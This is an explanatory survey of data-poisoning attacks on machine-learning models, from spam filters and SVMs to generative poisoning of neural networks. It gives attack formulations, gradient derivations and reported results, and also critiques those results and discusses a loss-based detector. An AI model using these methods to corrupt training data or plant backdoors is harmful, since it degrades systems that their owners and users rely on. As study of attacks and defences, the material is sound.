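# Data poisoning of neural networks, from the first generative attacks to language models

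## How training data became a target, to 2016

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it fails or behaves as an attacker wants. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to an already trained model, as a spammer does by misspelling a telltale word. Research on poisoning began in the 2000s with spam filters and detectors of computer worms, turned to neural networks in 2017 and has since reached large language models. Much of the practical concern depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of samples, because growing datasets make only the first kind of attack harder.

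### Learning from examples

Most models in the early work were classifiers, functions that assign an input to one of several classes. For example, a classifier might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or identify an image of a handwritten digit as "7" or "1". A training algorithm sets the classifier's adjustable numbers, called parameters, using a training set of examples that each come with a class, called a label. It searches for parameters with a low loss, which is a score for how much the classifier's outputs disagree with the labels. Many algorithms use the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. They adjust the parameters by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, then recompute the gradient and repeat.

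This procedure does not check where the examples came from. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an outsider usually cannot get into an existing training database but can often supply new data. Security companies collect malware from public repositories and from honeypots, decoy machines that wait for an attack, so malware writers supply part of the training set. Organisations that cannot afford to gather and label their own data take it from outside sources. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) list real-world cases in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them, and a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search under the tag "Jewish baby strollers".

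### Goals, powers and knowledge

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. The number of such samples is the poison count, and their fraction of the training data is the poison share.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs; some papers call it an availability attack because it makes the system unusable. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. A backdoor is behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a street-sign classifier with a backdoor might classify every stop sign correctly except those with a small coloured square in one corner. The attacker must control an input at the time of use as well as some training data, but the owner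 is less likely to notice the attack because clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary, unaltered test inputs) can stay the same. Papers on backdoors therefore report both clean accuracy and the attack success rate, which is the fraction of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the training data. Some can only add samples, while others can alter existing ones. The amount they can poison is usually limited, and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical limit at under 30% of the data, which is still a large share. Control over labels matters at least as much. Dirty-label poison carries a wrong label, and in the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker changes nothing else. When trusted people assign the labels, the attacker needs clean-label poison,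 which carries the label a human would give it.

Many papers assume the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the learned parameters. This is rarely realistic, but *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) defends it as a worst case, because a system that relies on secrecy is only as safe as its secrets. An attacker who knows less can gather similar data, train a surrogate model on it and make the poison against the surrogate. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that poison made against one model also works when a different model is trained on it.

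### The bilevel problem

The attacker chooses data, but the damage appears only in the model that the victim later trains on those data. Anyone who wants the best possible poison therefore has to anticipate the training. In a notation slightly simpler than that of Cinà and colleagues, an indiscriminate attack is the problem

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

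$D$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison, $\Delta$ the set of poison the attacker can insert, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The condition on the right describes the victim, who minimises the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean data and poison together to get $\theta^{*}$. The expression on the left describes the attacker, who wants that model to have a high loss $L$ on a separate set $V$ of clean examples. This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation contains another. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $V$ with the chosen inputs and the labels the attacker wants them to get, then minimises $L$ instead of maximising it.

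Suppose a classifier separates two classes of points on a line by placing a boundary midway between the class means. Class A has nine clean points at 0 and class B is centred at 10, so the boundary is at 5. An attacker adds one point at 20 and labels it A. This moves the mean of A to 20/10 = 2 and the boundary to 6, so the classifier now labels any genuine B between 5 and 6 as A. If A had 99 clean points, the same poison would move its mean to 0.2 and the boundary to 5.1, so ten times the data would cut the effect to a tenth. If A had nine clean points but a filter removed anything labelled A beyond 4, the attacker's best option would be a point at 4, which would move the mean to 0.4 and the boundary to 5.2.

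In general, the boundary sits at $5 + sx/2$, where $s$ is the poison's share of class A and $x$ is its position. For poison at a given position, only its share of the class matters. To move the boundary back to 6 against 99 clean points, the attacker needs eleven points at 20, which is again one tenth of the class. Evading the filter requires a larger share, with nine poisoned points against nine clean ones to put the boundary at 6.

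But that is true of averages, which give every point the same weight. Other learners weight points unequally, as attacks built before 2017 show.

### Spam filters

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. There were earlier poisoning attacks, mostly on programs that derive blocking rules for worms from network traffic, but this one has the clearest numbers. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

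$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S(w)/N_S$ is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and $N_H(w)/N_H$ the same fraction for legitimate ones. The filter then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message, and sorts the message into legitimate, unsure or spam.

The attacker in this study could write the body of an email but not its header, and the victim always labelled the attacker's mail as spam. Because that label was correct, the poison was clean-label in today's terms, years before anyone made clean-label poison for images. Nelson and colleagues filled each message with an enormous list of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter would treat those words as signs of spam. They called this a dictionary attack.

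The formula explains why few messages suffice. If a filter is trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a word that occurs in 100 of the legitimate ones and in no spam has a score of 0. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to about 0.5, or to about 0.9 if the word occurs in only ten legitimate messages. Most words are rare, so the attack messages usually have to outweigh only the few legitimate messages that contain a given word.

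With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 poison messages (1%) made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The poison messages contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Messages containing the 98,568 words of an English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings found in real email.

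The 1% figure counts messages and understates the attacker's share of the text, as Nelson and colleagues themselves note, because the attack messages were huge. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so roughly 86% of the text in the training set came from the attacker.

They also tried a targeted version, the focused attack. In their example, a contractor wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder, so he sends the victim spam containing the rival's names and products. The attacker had to guess which words the future email would contain. With 5,000 clean messages in the inbox, 100 attack messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. This kind of poison is hard to filter out because it affects a message that has not yet arrived and may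 not change how the filter classifies other mail.

### Support vector machines

An attack on SpamBayes needs no optimisation, because each word has its own score and adding words never hurts the attack, so the best poison is every available word. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine (SVM), for which the best poison is not obvious. In its basic form, an SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary. It picks the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side, with a penalty for each training point that violates the margin. The solution gives each training point a weight between 0 and a cap $C$. Points beyond the margin, called reserve points, get weight 0 and have no influence on the boundary. Points exactly on the margin usually get a weight in between, and points that violate the margin get $C$.

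The attack takes a clean example from one class and gives it the other class's label, such as labeling an image of a 7 as "1". It then changes the pixels in small steps, in whatever direction most increases the loss on a separate validation set. That direction is hard to find because the best boundary changes whenever the poisoned image does, and retraining an SVM for every possible small change to 784 pixels would take far too much computation.

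The optimality conditions of the SVM, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions, make this unnecessary. They are equations that any optimal solution satisfies. One of them holds for every point on the margin and fixes its distance from the boundary; another makes the weights of the two classes balance. Both have to remain true after a tiny change to the poison, so one can differentiate them and set the result to zero:

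$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u}\,\alpha_c + y_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad y_s^{\top}\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial u} = 0$$

The matrix $Q$ holds the similarity of each pair of points, with a sign set by their labels $y$. The index $s$ runs over the points on the margin, $c$ is the poisoned point, and $u$ is the direction in which it moves. The unknowns are the rates at which the weights $\alpha$ and the offset $b$ of the boundary respond. Solving this linear system takes one inversion of a matrix no larger than the number of points on the margin plus one. The chain rule then gives the gradient that the attacker needs. This calculation holds only while no point passes from one group to another (from the margin to the reserve, for instance), so the attack moves in very small steps and updates the SVM after each.

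Biggio and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. They trained each SVM on 100 images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than flipping one label did. The finished poisoned image looks like a blur of both digits. For example, the foot of the 7 straightens to look more like a 1.

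Biggio and colleagues qualified that result in their 2014 chapter. The single images were the best of five attempts from different starting points. In averaged runs without this selection, the attacker needed at least 4 to 6% of the training data to reach the same error, and the results varied widely from run to run. In a training set of 100 images, that is still only four to six images. Because the size of the training set was fixed, the experiment cannot show whether an attack on 10,000 training images would need a similar number of poisoned images or a similar percentage.

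The attacker here also knew the whole training set and chose the labels. The 2012 paper describes the assumption about choosing labels as an important practical limitation. For example, a spammer can send any message, but the recipient decides whether to label it spam.

### Convex learners, and the trouble with neural networks

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that the trick with the optimality conditions is not peculiar to SVMs. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known that solves all of them. If the victim's training problem is convex, though, and satisfies some regularity conditions, the attacker can replace it with its KKT conditions and is left with a single optimisation under constraints. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so that any point where the slope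 is zero is a lowest point. For a learner without constraints of its own, the response of the parameters to the data is

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial D} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta \, \partial D}$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. We can check the formula on the classifier on a line, where the mean of class A minimises the sum of squared distances to its points. With ten points, the second derivative of that sum is 20, the mixed derivative for the poisoned point is −2, and the formula gives 1/10. Moving the poisoned point by 20 therefore moves the mean by 2, as before. With 100 points, the Hessian is 200 and the response falls to 1/100, the same dilution as before.

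Mei and Zhu also changed the attacker's aim. Their attacker wants to produce a particular model, rather than maximum error, with the smallest total change to the data. One example uses the number of days per winter that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A straight line through the 101 values slopes downwards, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants it flat. If the total change is measured as the sum of the squared changes, the best attack shifts values all along the series a little. If it is measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack moves the last value by a lot and leaves the other 100 alone. Both attacks make the line equally flat. So even with the learner and the goal fixed, the number of poisoned samples can depend on how the attacker measures change, and that number alone is a poor measure of how much an attack has altered the data.

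The method covered SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression, but not neural networks. It assumed an attacker who knew the learning algorithm and could alter continuous values. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2017) observed that researchers had so far devised such attacks only for a limited set of binary classifiers, and attributed this to the complexity of computing the gradient.

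The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many valleys, and the one where training ends up depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. A slope of zero therefore no longer identifies the model the victim will get, and in practice training often stops before the slope reaches zero. Training a network takes only first derivatives of the loss, but calculating how the outcome of training responds to the data also takes second derivatives. For the SVM on digits, this meant inverting a matrix with at most about a hundred rows. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a million rows and a trillion entries, and because the loss is not convex, it may have no inverse. The alternative is to differentiate through every step of the training run for every adjustment to the poison. The first attacks on neural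 networks, in 2017, were largely attempts to make that computation practical or to avoid it.

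## The first generator of poisoned data, 2017

Some neural networks keep learning after their release. For example, a speech recogniser on a phone can collect what its user says and retrain on it. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) studied how an attacker could ruin such a network by feeding it bad samples. They described two indiscriminate attacks. One works out the best change to a poisoned image pixel by pixel, and the other trains a second network, the generator, to produce the image.

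In both attacks, the attacker knows the structure of the victim's network and the value of every parameter, but cannot change the parameters directly. The attacker can add any image to the incoming training data and give it any label, so the poison is dirty-label.

### One training step in place of a whole run

The bilevel problem requires the attacker to anticipate a whole training run. Yang and colleagues shortened that run to one step. Their direct gradient method starts from a network that has already learned from clean data and has parameters $w$. The network receives a poisoned image $x_p$ with a wrong label and takes one gradient step on it:

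$$w' = w - \alpha \frac{\partial L_p}{\partial w}$$

$L_p$ is the loss on the poisoned image and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The attacker then runs a group of clean images through the updated network and adds up their losses to get $L_c$, which should be as high as possible. The poisoned image affects $L_c$ only through $w'$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial x_p} = \frac{\partial L_c}{\partial w'}\frac{\partial w'}{\partial x_p} = -\alpha\, \frac{\partial L_c}{\partial w'}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}$$

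This resembles the formula Mei and Zhu used for convex learners, with the fixed step size $\alpha$ in place of the inverse Hessian. The attacker no longer needs a matrix with a trillion entries, but the step size doesn't reflect how much clean data the model had learned from, as the Hessian did.

In the example of the classifier on a line, a poisoned point at 20 moved the mean of class A to 2 when the class had nine clean points at 0, but only to 0.2 when it had 99. If the classifier instead keeps its old mean and takes one gradient step on the squared distance to the new point, with $\alpha = 0.05$, the mean moves to 2 × 0.05 × 20 = 2, however many clean points it was computed from.

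Yang and colleagues considered the remaining part, the mixed second derivative, too difficult to derive as a formula or to obtain with backpropagation, the standard procedure that computes a network's gradient layer by layer from the output backwards. They estimated the whole gradient by trial instead. The attacker changes one pixel slightly, trains the network on the altered image, measures the loss on the clean group again and divides the difference by the size of the change. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so one round takes 784 trials. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, takes 3,072. After each round the attacker moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and stops once the loss hardly changes.

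There was a much cheaper way. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, whose back-gradient paper came out five months later, never computed the second derivative itself. The attacker only needs its product with one vector, $z = \partial L_c/\partial w'$, and can get that from two ordinary gradients:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial x_p\,\partial w}\, z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{h}\Big[\nabla_{x} L_p(x_p,\, w + hz) - \nabla_{x} L_p(x_p,\, w)\Big]$$

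Here $h$ is a small number. In Yang and colleagues' setting, the attacker would run the clean group through the network once to find $z$, then compute two gradients on the single poisoned image, regardless of how many pixels it has. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives an exact version, which takes the dot product of $z$ with the ordinary gradient, then differentiates the result. This takes about as much computation as normal forward and backward passes through the network. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues took the technique from earlier work, so it was already available in March 2017. The direct gradient method, which Yang and colleagues used as the baseline for their generator, was slow because of how they computed the gradient.

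### The generator and its "discriminator"

The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds an image from them. For MNIST it has layers of 784, 200, 200 and 784 units. The attacker trains it beforehand. In each round of the attack, the generator produces a poisoned image and the victim's network takes one update on it. The attacker then measures the loss on the clean group and compares it with the loss from the previous round. If the loss has risen, the last change to the generator helped the attack; if not, the attacker penalises that change. The comparison gives a weight, which the attacker applies to a gradient from the victim's network before using that gradient to adjust the generator. Each round requires one update of the victim's network instead of hundreds or thousands.

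Yang and colleagues borrowed their terms from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator makes fake samples and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator to make more realistic samples. Yang and colleagues call the victim's network the discriminator, but it only classifies images and supplies losses and gradients, so nothing in the loop rewards a poisoned image for looking genuine. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) makes the same criticism and introduces pGAN, which adds a discriminator that does judge realism. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a later survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes generative attacks in general as producing highly realistic poison, but this does not fit Yang and colleagues' attack, the first of them.

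There is a more serious problem with the gradient. Yang and colleagues argue that the loop computes the second derivative implicitly, because one first derivative comes from the victim's network and another updates the generator. If $\phi$ stands for the generator's parameters, the gradient that the generator should follow is

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial \phi} = -\alpha\, \frac{\partial L_c}{\partial w'}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_p}{\partial w\,\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial \phi}$$

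The gradient in their algorithm, $\partial L_c/\partial x_c$, measures how the loss would change if a clean image $x_c$ changed while the network stayed the same. The generator does not make the clean images, so the chain rule does not connect this gradient to $\phi$. The calculation still runs because clean and poisoned images have the same number of pixels. But it has no term for how the poison changes the network. That term requires a second derivative, which multiplying two first derivatives does not produce.

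The two gradients can point in opposite directions. On the line, the poisoned point at 20 has moved the mean of class A to 2, so the squared distance from a clean point at 0 to the mean is 4. Moving the poison one unit further right moves the mean by 0.1 and raises that loss by about 0.4, so the attacker should move it right. The gradient with respect to the clean point is −4, because moving the clean point left takes it further from the mean. A generator that followed this gradient would move its poison left, back towards the genuine data.

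The weight can correct this to some extent. If the loss falls after a step, a negative weight reverses the next one, which would be enough if there were only one dimension to search. But an image has hundreds of pixels, and a single number per round doesn't show which of them were changed in the wrong direction. The method is therefore closer to trial and error, guided by a rough estimate of which pixels the network is sensitive to, than to gradient ascent on the attacker's objective. It may still work well as a heuristic. Yang and colleagues did not report a run with a random direction in place of the clean-image gradient, which would have shown whether that gradient helps at all.

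### Speed and damage

The MNIST victim was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 96.82% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 victim was LeNet, an early design for image recognition, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers and 71.20% accuracy. Each attack inserted one poisoned image at a time.

The direct method usually started from a genuine image with a wrong label, such as a 5 labelled "6". The image changed gradually but still looked like a 5 at the end. The researchers also tried starting from random noise labelled "6". They expected the result to look nothing like a 6, but it became a blurry 6. They tentatively suggested that the most harmful pattern has the structure of the class but very different features. The noise also took longer to do damage than the genuine image.

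They varied the number of clean images used to measure the loss. The table shows the average time in seconds to make one poisoned image and the lowest accuracy that the victim's network reached during the attack.

| Data | Clean images | Generator: seconds | Generator: accuracy | Direct method: seconds | Direct method: accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 3.88 | 16.59% | 345.85 | 8.84% | 89× |
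| MNIST | 100 | 3.41 | 17.03% | 36.18 | 9.64% | 11× |
| MNIST | 10 | 3.84 | 16.41% | 4.18 | 9.67% | 1.1× |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 14.40 | 20.74% | 3,447.80 | 20.51% | 239× |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 11.69 | 20.88% | 580.70 | 20.91% | 50× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12.56 | 23.40% | 259.60 | 20.81% | 21× |

The 239-fold speedup given in the abstract comes from a setting with many clean images, which suits the generator best because the direct method repeats its measurement on every clean image for every pixel. The extra images helped the direct method very little, since it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.81% with ten and to 20.51% with a thousand. An attacker who wanted speed would use ten, which reduces the generator's speed advantage on CIFAR-10 to about twentyfold. That advantage disappears on MNIST, where the direct method with ten clean images took 4.18 seconds and did more damage than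 the generator did in any setting. However, Yang and colleagues report that larger groups of clean images made the direct attack steadier, and more effective when it started from noise.

The paper attributes the generator's weaker result on MNIST to the small network used there. It predicts that the method will do better on larger networks because the two attacks were about equally damaging on CIFAR-10. This prediction rests on only two networks, both small even by the standards of 2017. The reported times probably also exclude training the autoencoder, which the algorithm takes as given.

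### Updating a trained model and training from scratch

A fall from 96.82% to 8.84% is a very large effect for poison inserted one image at a time, since one image is less than 0.002% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. But the network had already finished training on the clean data when it took a step on the poisoned image alone, so poison made up 100% of the data in that step.

Before any optimisation, a single update on the starting image had already reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to about 70%. Yang and colleagues mention this to show that unoptimised data are not effective enough. It also means that one ordinary labelling mistake could reduce this network's accuracy by more than a quarter, which suggests that the update was very large.

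We can work out roughly what such an update does. Suppose the network turns its final scores into probabilities and uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. Considering only the weights of the last layer, one step on the poisoned image changes the score of class $k$ for any other image $x$ by

$$\Delta s_k(x) = \alpha\,(t_k - p_k)\; h(x_p)\cdot h(x)$$

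Here $p_k$ is the probability that the network gave to class $k$ for the poisoned image, $t_k$ is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class, and $h$ is the hidden layer's activations. For a 5 labelled "6", the bracket is close to +1 for class 6 and close to −1 for class 5, so every image that activates some of the same hidden units gets a higher score for 6. If the overlap $h(x_p)\cdot h(x)$ is 10, a step size of 0.01 raises that score by 0.1, which rarely changes an answer. A step size of 1 raises it by 10, and the network may then classify almost every image as a 6. It would then be right about one time in ten, which is close to the final accuracy of the direct method on MNIST. Yang and colleagues do not break the errors down by class, so this explanation remains a guess. They also use $\alpha$ for both the network's step size and the size of the changes to the image, and give an example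 value (0.1) only for the image.

In ordinary training, each step uses the average gradient of a batch of images. With one mislabelled image in a batch of 100, the push towards 6 would be a hundredth as strong, and the gradients from the other 99 images would correct the network if it began to misread them.

It is not quite clear how many updates produced the lowest accuracies. Both algorithms, as written, inject each new version of the image into the original network, so each accuracy is measured after a single update. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues say that the poison compromises the network gradually, which would mean that the updates accumulate. In either case, the network receives no clean training data between poisoned images.

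Poison did far less damage to a network trained from scratch. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) trained a somewhat larger MNIST network from random starting parameters on clean data mixed with poison, at 3% of the size of the training set. Wrong labels alone, on more than a thousand images, reduced its accuracy from 98.04% to 97.99%. Their own optimised poison reduced it to 96.54%. They argue that an attacker should not assume the victim will take only one training step, because people usually train a model until it stops improving before using it. The two networks differ in size and training, but that can hardly explain why one wrong label lowered accuracy by about 27 points in one case and more than a thousand lowered it by 0.05 points in the other.

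Surveys have blurred this distinction by describing the attack by Yang and colleagues in ways that don't match the experiments. Cinà and colleagues classify it under training from scratch, which they define as training from random initial parameters. Zhao and colleagues write it as a bilevel problem in which the victim fully minimises its loss on the poison.

Yang and colleagues warn that regular, continuous retraining of a much larger network could weaken the attack, so accuracy might not fall as far in practice. The classifier on a line shows how this can happen. After one poisoned update, its mean is at 2. Each later update on a genuine point at 0 moves the mean a tenth of the way back, so it falls to about 0.7 after ten such points and below 0.2 after 22. The attacker therefore has to keep supplying poison to maintain the damage, and the poison's share of recent updates matters more than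 its share of all the data the model has seen.

### Detecting the poison by its loss

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to detect both attacks. The victim records the loss on every new training sample and counts a warning whenever the loss exceeds a threshold. After a set number of warnings, the victim tests the network on clean validation data. If the accuracy is abnormal, the victim raises an alarm; otherwise the count returns to zero. Training already involves calculating the loss, so this method adds almost no computation, unlike the usual alternative of testing the accuracy at regular intervals.

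The method detects this poison because the wrong label that makes the update large also makes the loss large. For example, if the network assigns an image of a 5 a probability of 0.97 for the label "5", the loss with that label is 0.03. If it assigns a probability of 0.001 to "6", the loss with that label is 6.9. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues compared normal samples with randomly chosen images that had artificial labels, and found a clear gap between the highest normal loss and the lowest poisoned loss. The gap remained when they used random noise as the poisoned images.

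That gap would probably be much harder to find on CIFAR-10, for which they show no such test. The CIFAR-10 network gets 29% of ordinary images wrong, and a genuine image that it misclassifies with high confidence can have as high a loss as a mislabelled one. The victim would have to accept many false warnings or set the threshold so high that the detector misses poison. The attacker also knows all the parameters and could calculate a poisoned image's loss before sending it. Yang and colleagues did not test the detector on an attacker who keeps that loss below the threshold.

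The victim also checks the accuracy only after several warnings, and by then the network may already have learned from the poison. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attack that exploits this kind of delay. The attacker first sends a series of batches that leave the accuracy unchanged but make the network sensitive to one particular later batch. In a simulation on CIFAR-10, a single update on that later batch then cut the accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. A model that learns from a stream of data can therefore lose most of its accuracy in one step, but this attack needed long preparation.

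### Making poison in bulk

Speed matters because most attacks on a full training set need many poisoned samples. At the speeds in the table for 1,000 clean images, poisoning 3% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take the direct method about 60 days and the generator about six hours. These estimates assume that poisoned images made one at a time still do damage when used together, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

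They did show that a network can replace the pixel-by-pixel search, and that the time per image then hardly depends on how many clean images the attacker uses to measure the damage. This opened the way to training a generator once and spreading that computation over all the poison it produces. Their own algorithm still runs the whole loop to return a single image. The autoencoder that Lu and colleagues built in 2022 can, once trained, turn thousands of images into poison in one pass, and the running time does not rise with the number of poisoned images. DeepConfuse, a generator from 2019, also produces correctly labelled poison in bulk, but it assumes an attacker who can alter most of the training set.

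## Lowering overall accuracy with a small share of poison, 2017 to 2023

Yang and colleagues updated an already trained network on poison alone, whereas most owners train on all their collected data, clean and poisoned together. Attacks published between 2017 and 2023 lowered the accuracy of networks trained on such mixtures, but by much less than a single poisoned update had.

### Running the training backwards

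In August 2017, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues differentiated through the training run itself, a method called back-gradient optimisation. The attacker trains a copy of the victim's model on clean data and poison for a limited number of steps $T$, then measures the loss $L$ of the resulting parameters $w_T$ on separate clean data. After that, the attacker goes back through the steps from last to first and keeps two running quantities. One of them, $d_w$, is how much $L$ would change if the parameters at that step changed. The other, $d_x$, adds up how much $L$ would change if the poisoned sample $x$ changed. At the start, $d_w$ is $\partial L/\partial w_T$ and $d_x$ is zero. At each step backwards, with step size $\eta$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the attacker computes

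$$d_x \leftarrow d_x - \eta\, d_w\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w\,\partial x}, \qquad d_w \leftarrow d_w - \eta\, d_w\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^2}$$

Updating $d_x$ adds the sample's direct effect on that training step, and updating $d_w$ carries the sensitivity back to the parameters before the step. The attacker can compute both matrix-vector products from ordinary gradients, as with a single training step.

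These derivatives depend on the parameters at each step, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. A network with ten million parameters that trains for 10,000 steps passes through 100 billion numbers. The attacker therefore recomputes them on the way back. Each training step subtracted $\eta$ times the gradient, so the attacker adds it again:

$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)$$

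This is an approximation for plain gradient descent, because the original step used the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, which the attacker does not have yet. The error stays small if the learning steps are small.

We can apply the procedure to the classifier on a line, where class A has nine clean points at 0 and a poisoned one at 20. Suppose the victim finds the mean of class A by gradient descent on the average squared distance, with a step size that halves the remaining distance each time. We then work backwards through the steps to find how far the mean moves when the poisoned point moves by 1. The last step contributes 0.05, the step before it 0.025, the one before that 0.0125, and so on. Five steps give 0.097, and with more steps the sum approaches 0.1, the value from the Hessian formula. With 100 points instead of ten, it approaches 0.01. A short training run can therefore give almost the right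 gradient, and this gradient includes the dilution by clean data that was missing when the network took one step on the poison alone. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues used between 60 and 200 steps in their experiments.

### Small models and a larger network

The experiments mostly attacked small models with very little training data. Detectors of spam and of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files) were trained on 100 examples each, plus up to 20 poisoned ones. When poison made up 15% of the training data, the error on spam rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. On ransomware, the network did no better than the linear classifiers. Another experiment attacked logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Sixty poisoned images almost doubled its error. In a separate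 run meant to make the classifier read 8s as 3s, 40 poisoned images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50%.

Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues also tested a larger network, with more than 450,000 parameters. It was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, and they trained it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poisoned images hardly raised its error, whereas the same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. The paper's conclusion that a small fraction of poison can significantly compromise neural networks is therefore based on its results for networks with ten hidden units. The researchers themselves note that deep networks seem more resilient and that their test of one was only a proof of concept.

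Poison also transferred unevenly between models. Poison made against one linear classifier worked about as well on the other, and had a smaller but noticeable effect on the ten-unit network. Poison made against that network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. Poison made against logistic regression had no effect on the CNN, and poison made against the CNN affected logistic regression no more than random wrong labels did.

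Five years later, Lu and colleagues ran the back-gradient attack on the whole of MNIST, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. It lowered the accuracy of a three-layer network by 0.37 percentage points and that of a CNN by 0.09. Because the attack makes one image at a time, it took 239 hours for the three-layer network and 2,153 hours, about three months, for the CNN. They also varied the size of the training set for the task of telling 1s from 7s, keeping the poison at 3%. Both the back-gradient attack and the 2012 attack on SVMs became weaker as the set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew with it.

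### A generator that has to look genuine

Optimising samples one by one is slow, and without further constraints the results are often outliers that a filter can remove. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2019 with pGAN, which trains three networks together. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into poisoned images with a label of the attacker's choice. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image with this label is genuine. The classifier $C$ stands for the victim and trains on a mixture of genuine images and poison. The attacker solves

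$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\,V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\,W(C,G)$$

with

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

$$W = -\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z[\ell_C(G(z))] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ell_C(x)]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\ell_C$ is the classifier's loss, and $\lambda$ is the share of poison in its training data. $V$ is high when the discriminator tells genuine and poisoned images apart, and $W$ is high when the classifier has a low loss on the training data. The discriminator is trained to raise $V$ and the classifier to raise $W$, while the generator is trained to lower both by making images that look genuine but that the classifier gets wrong.

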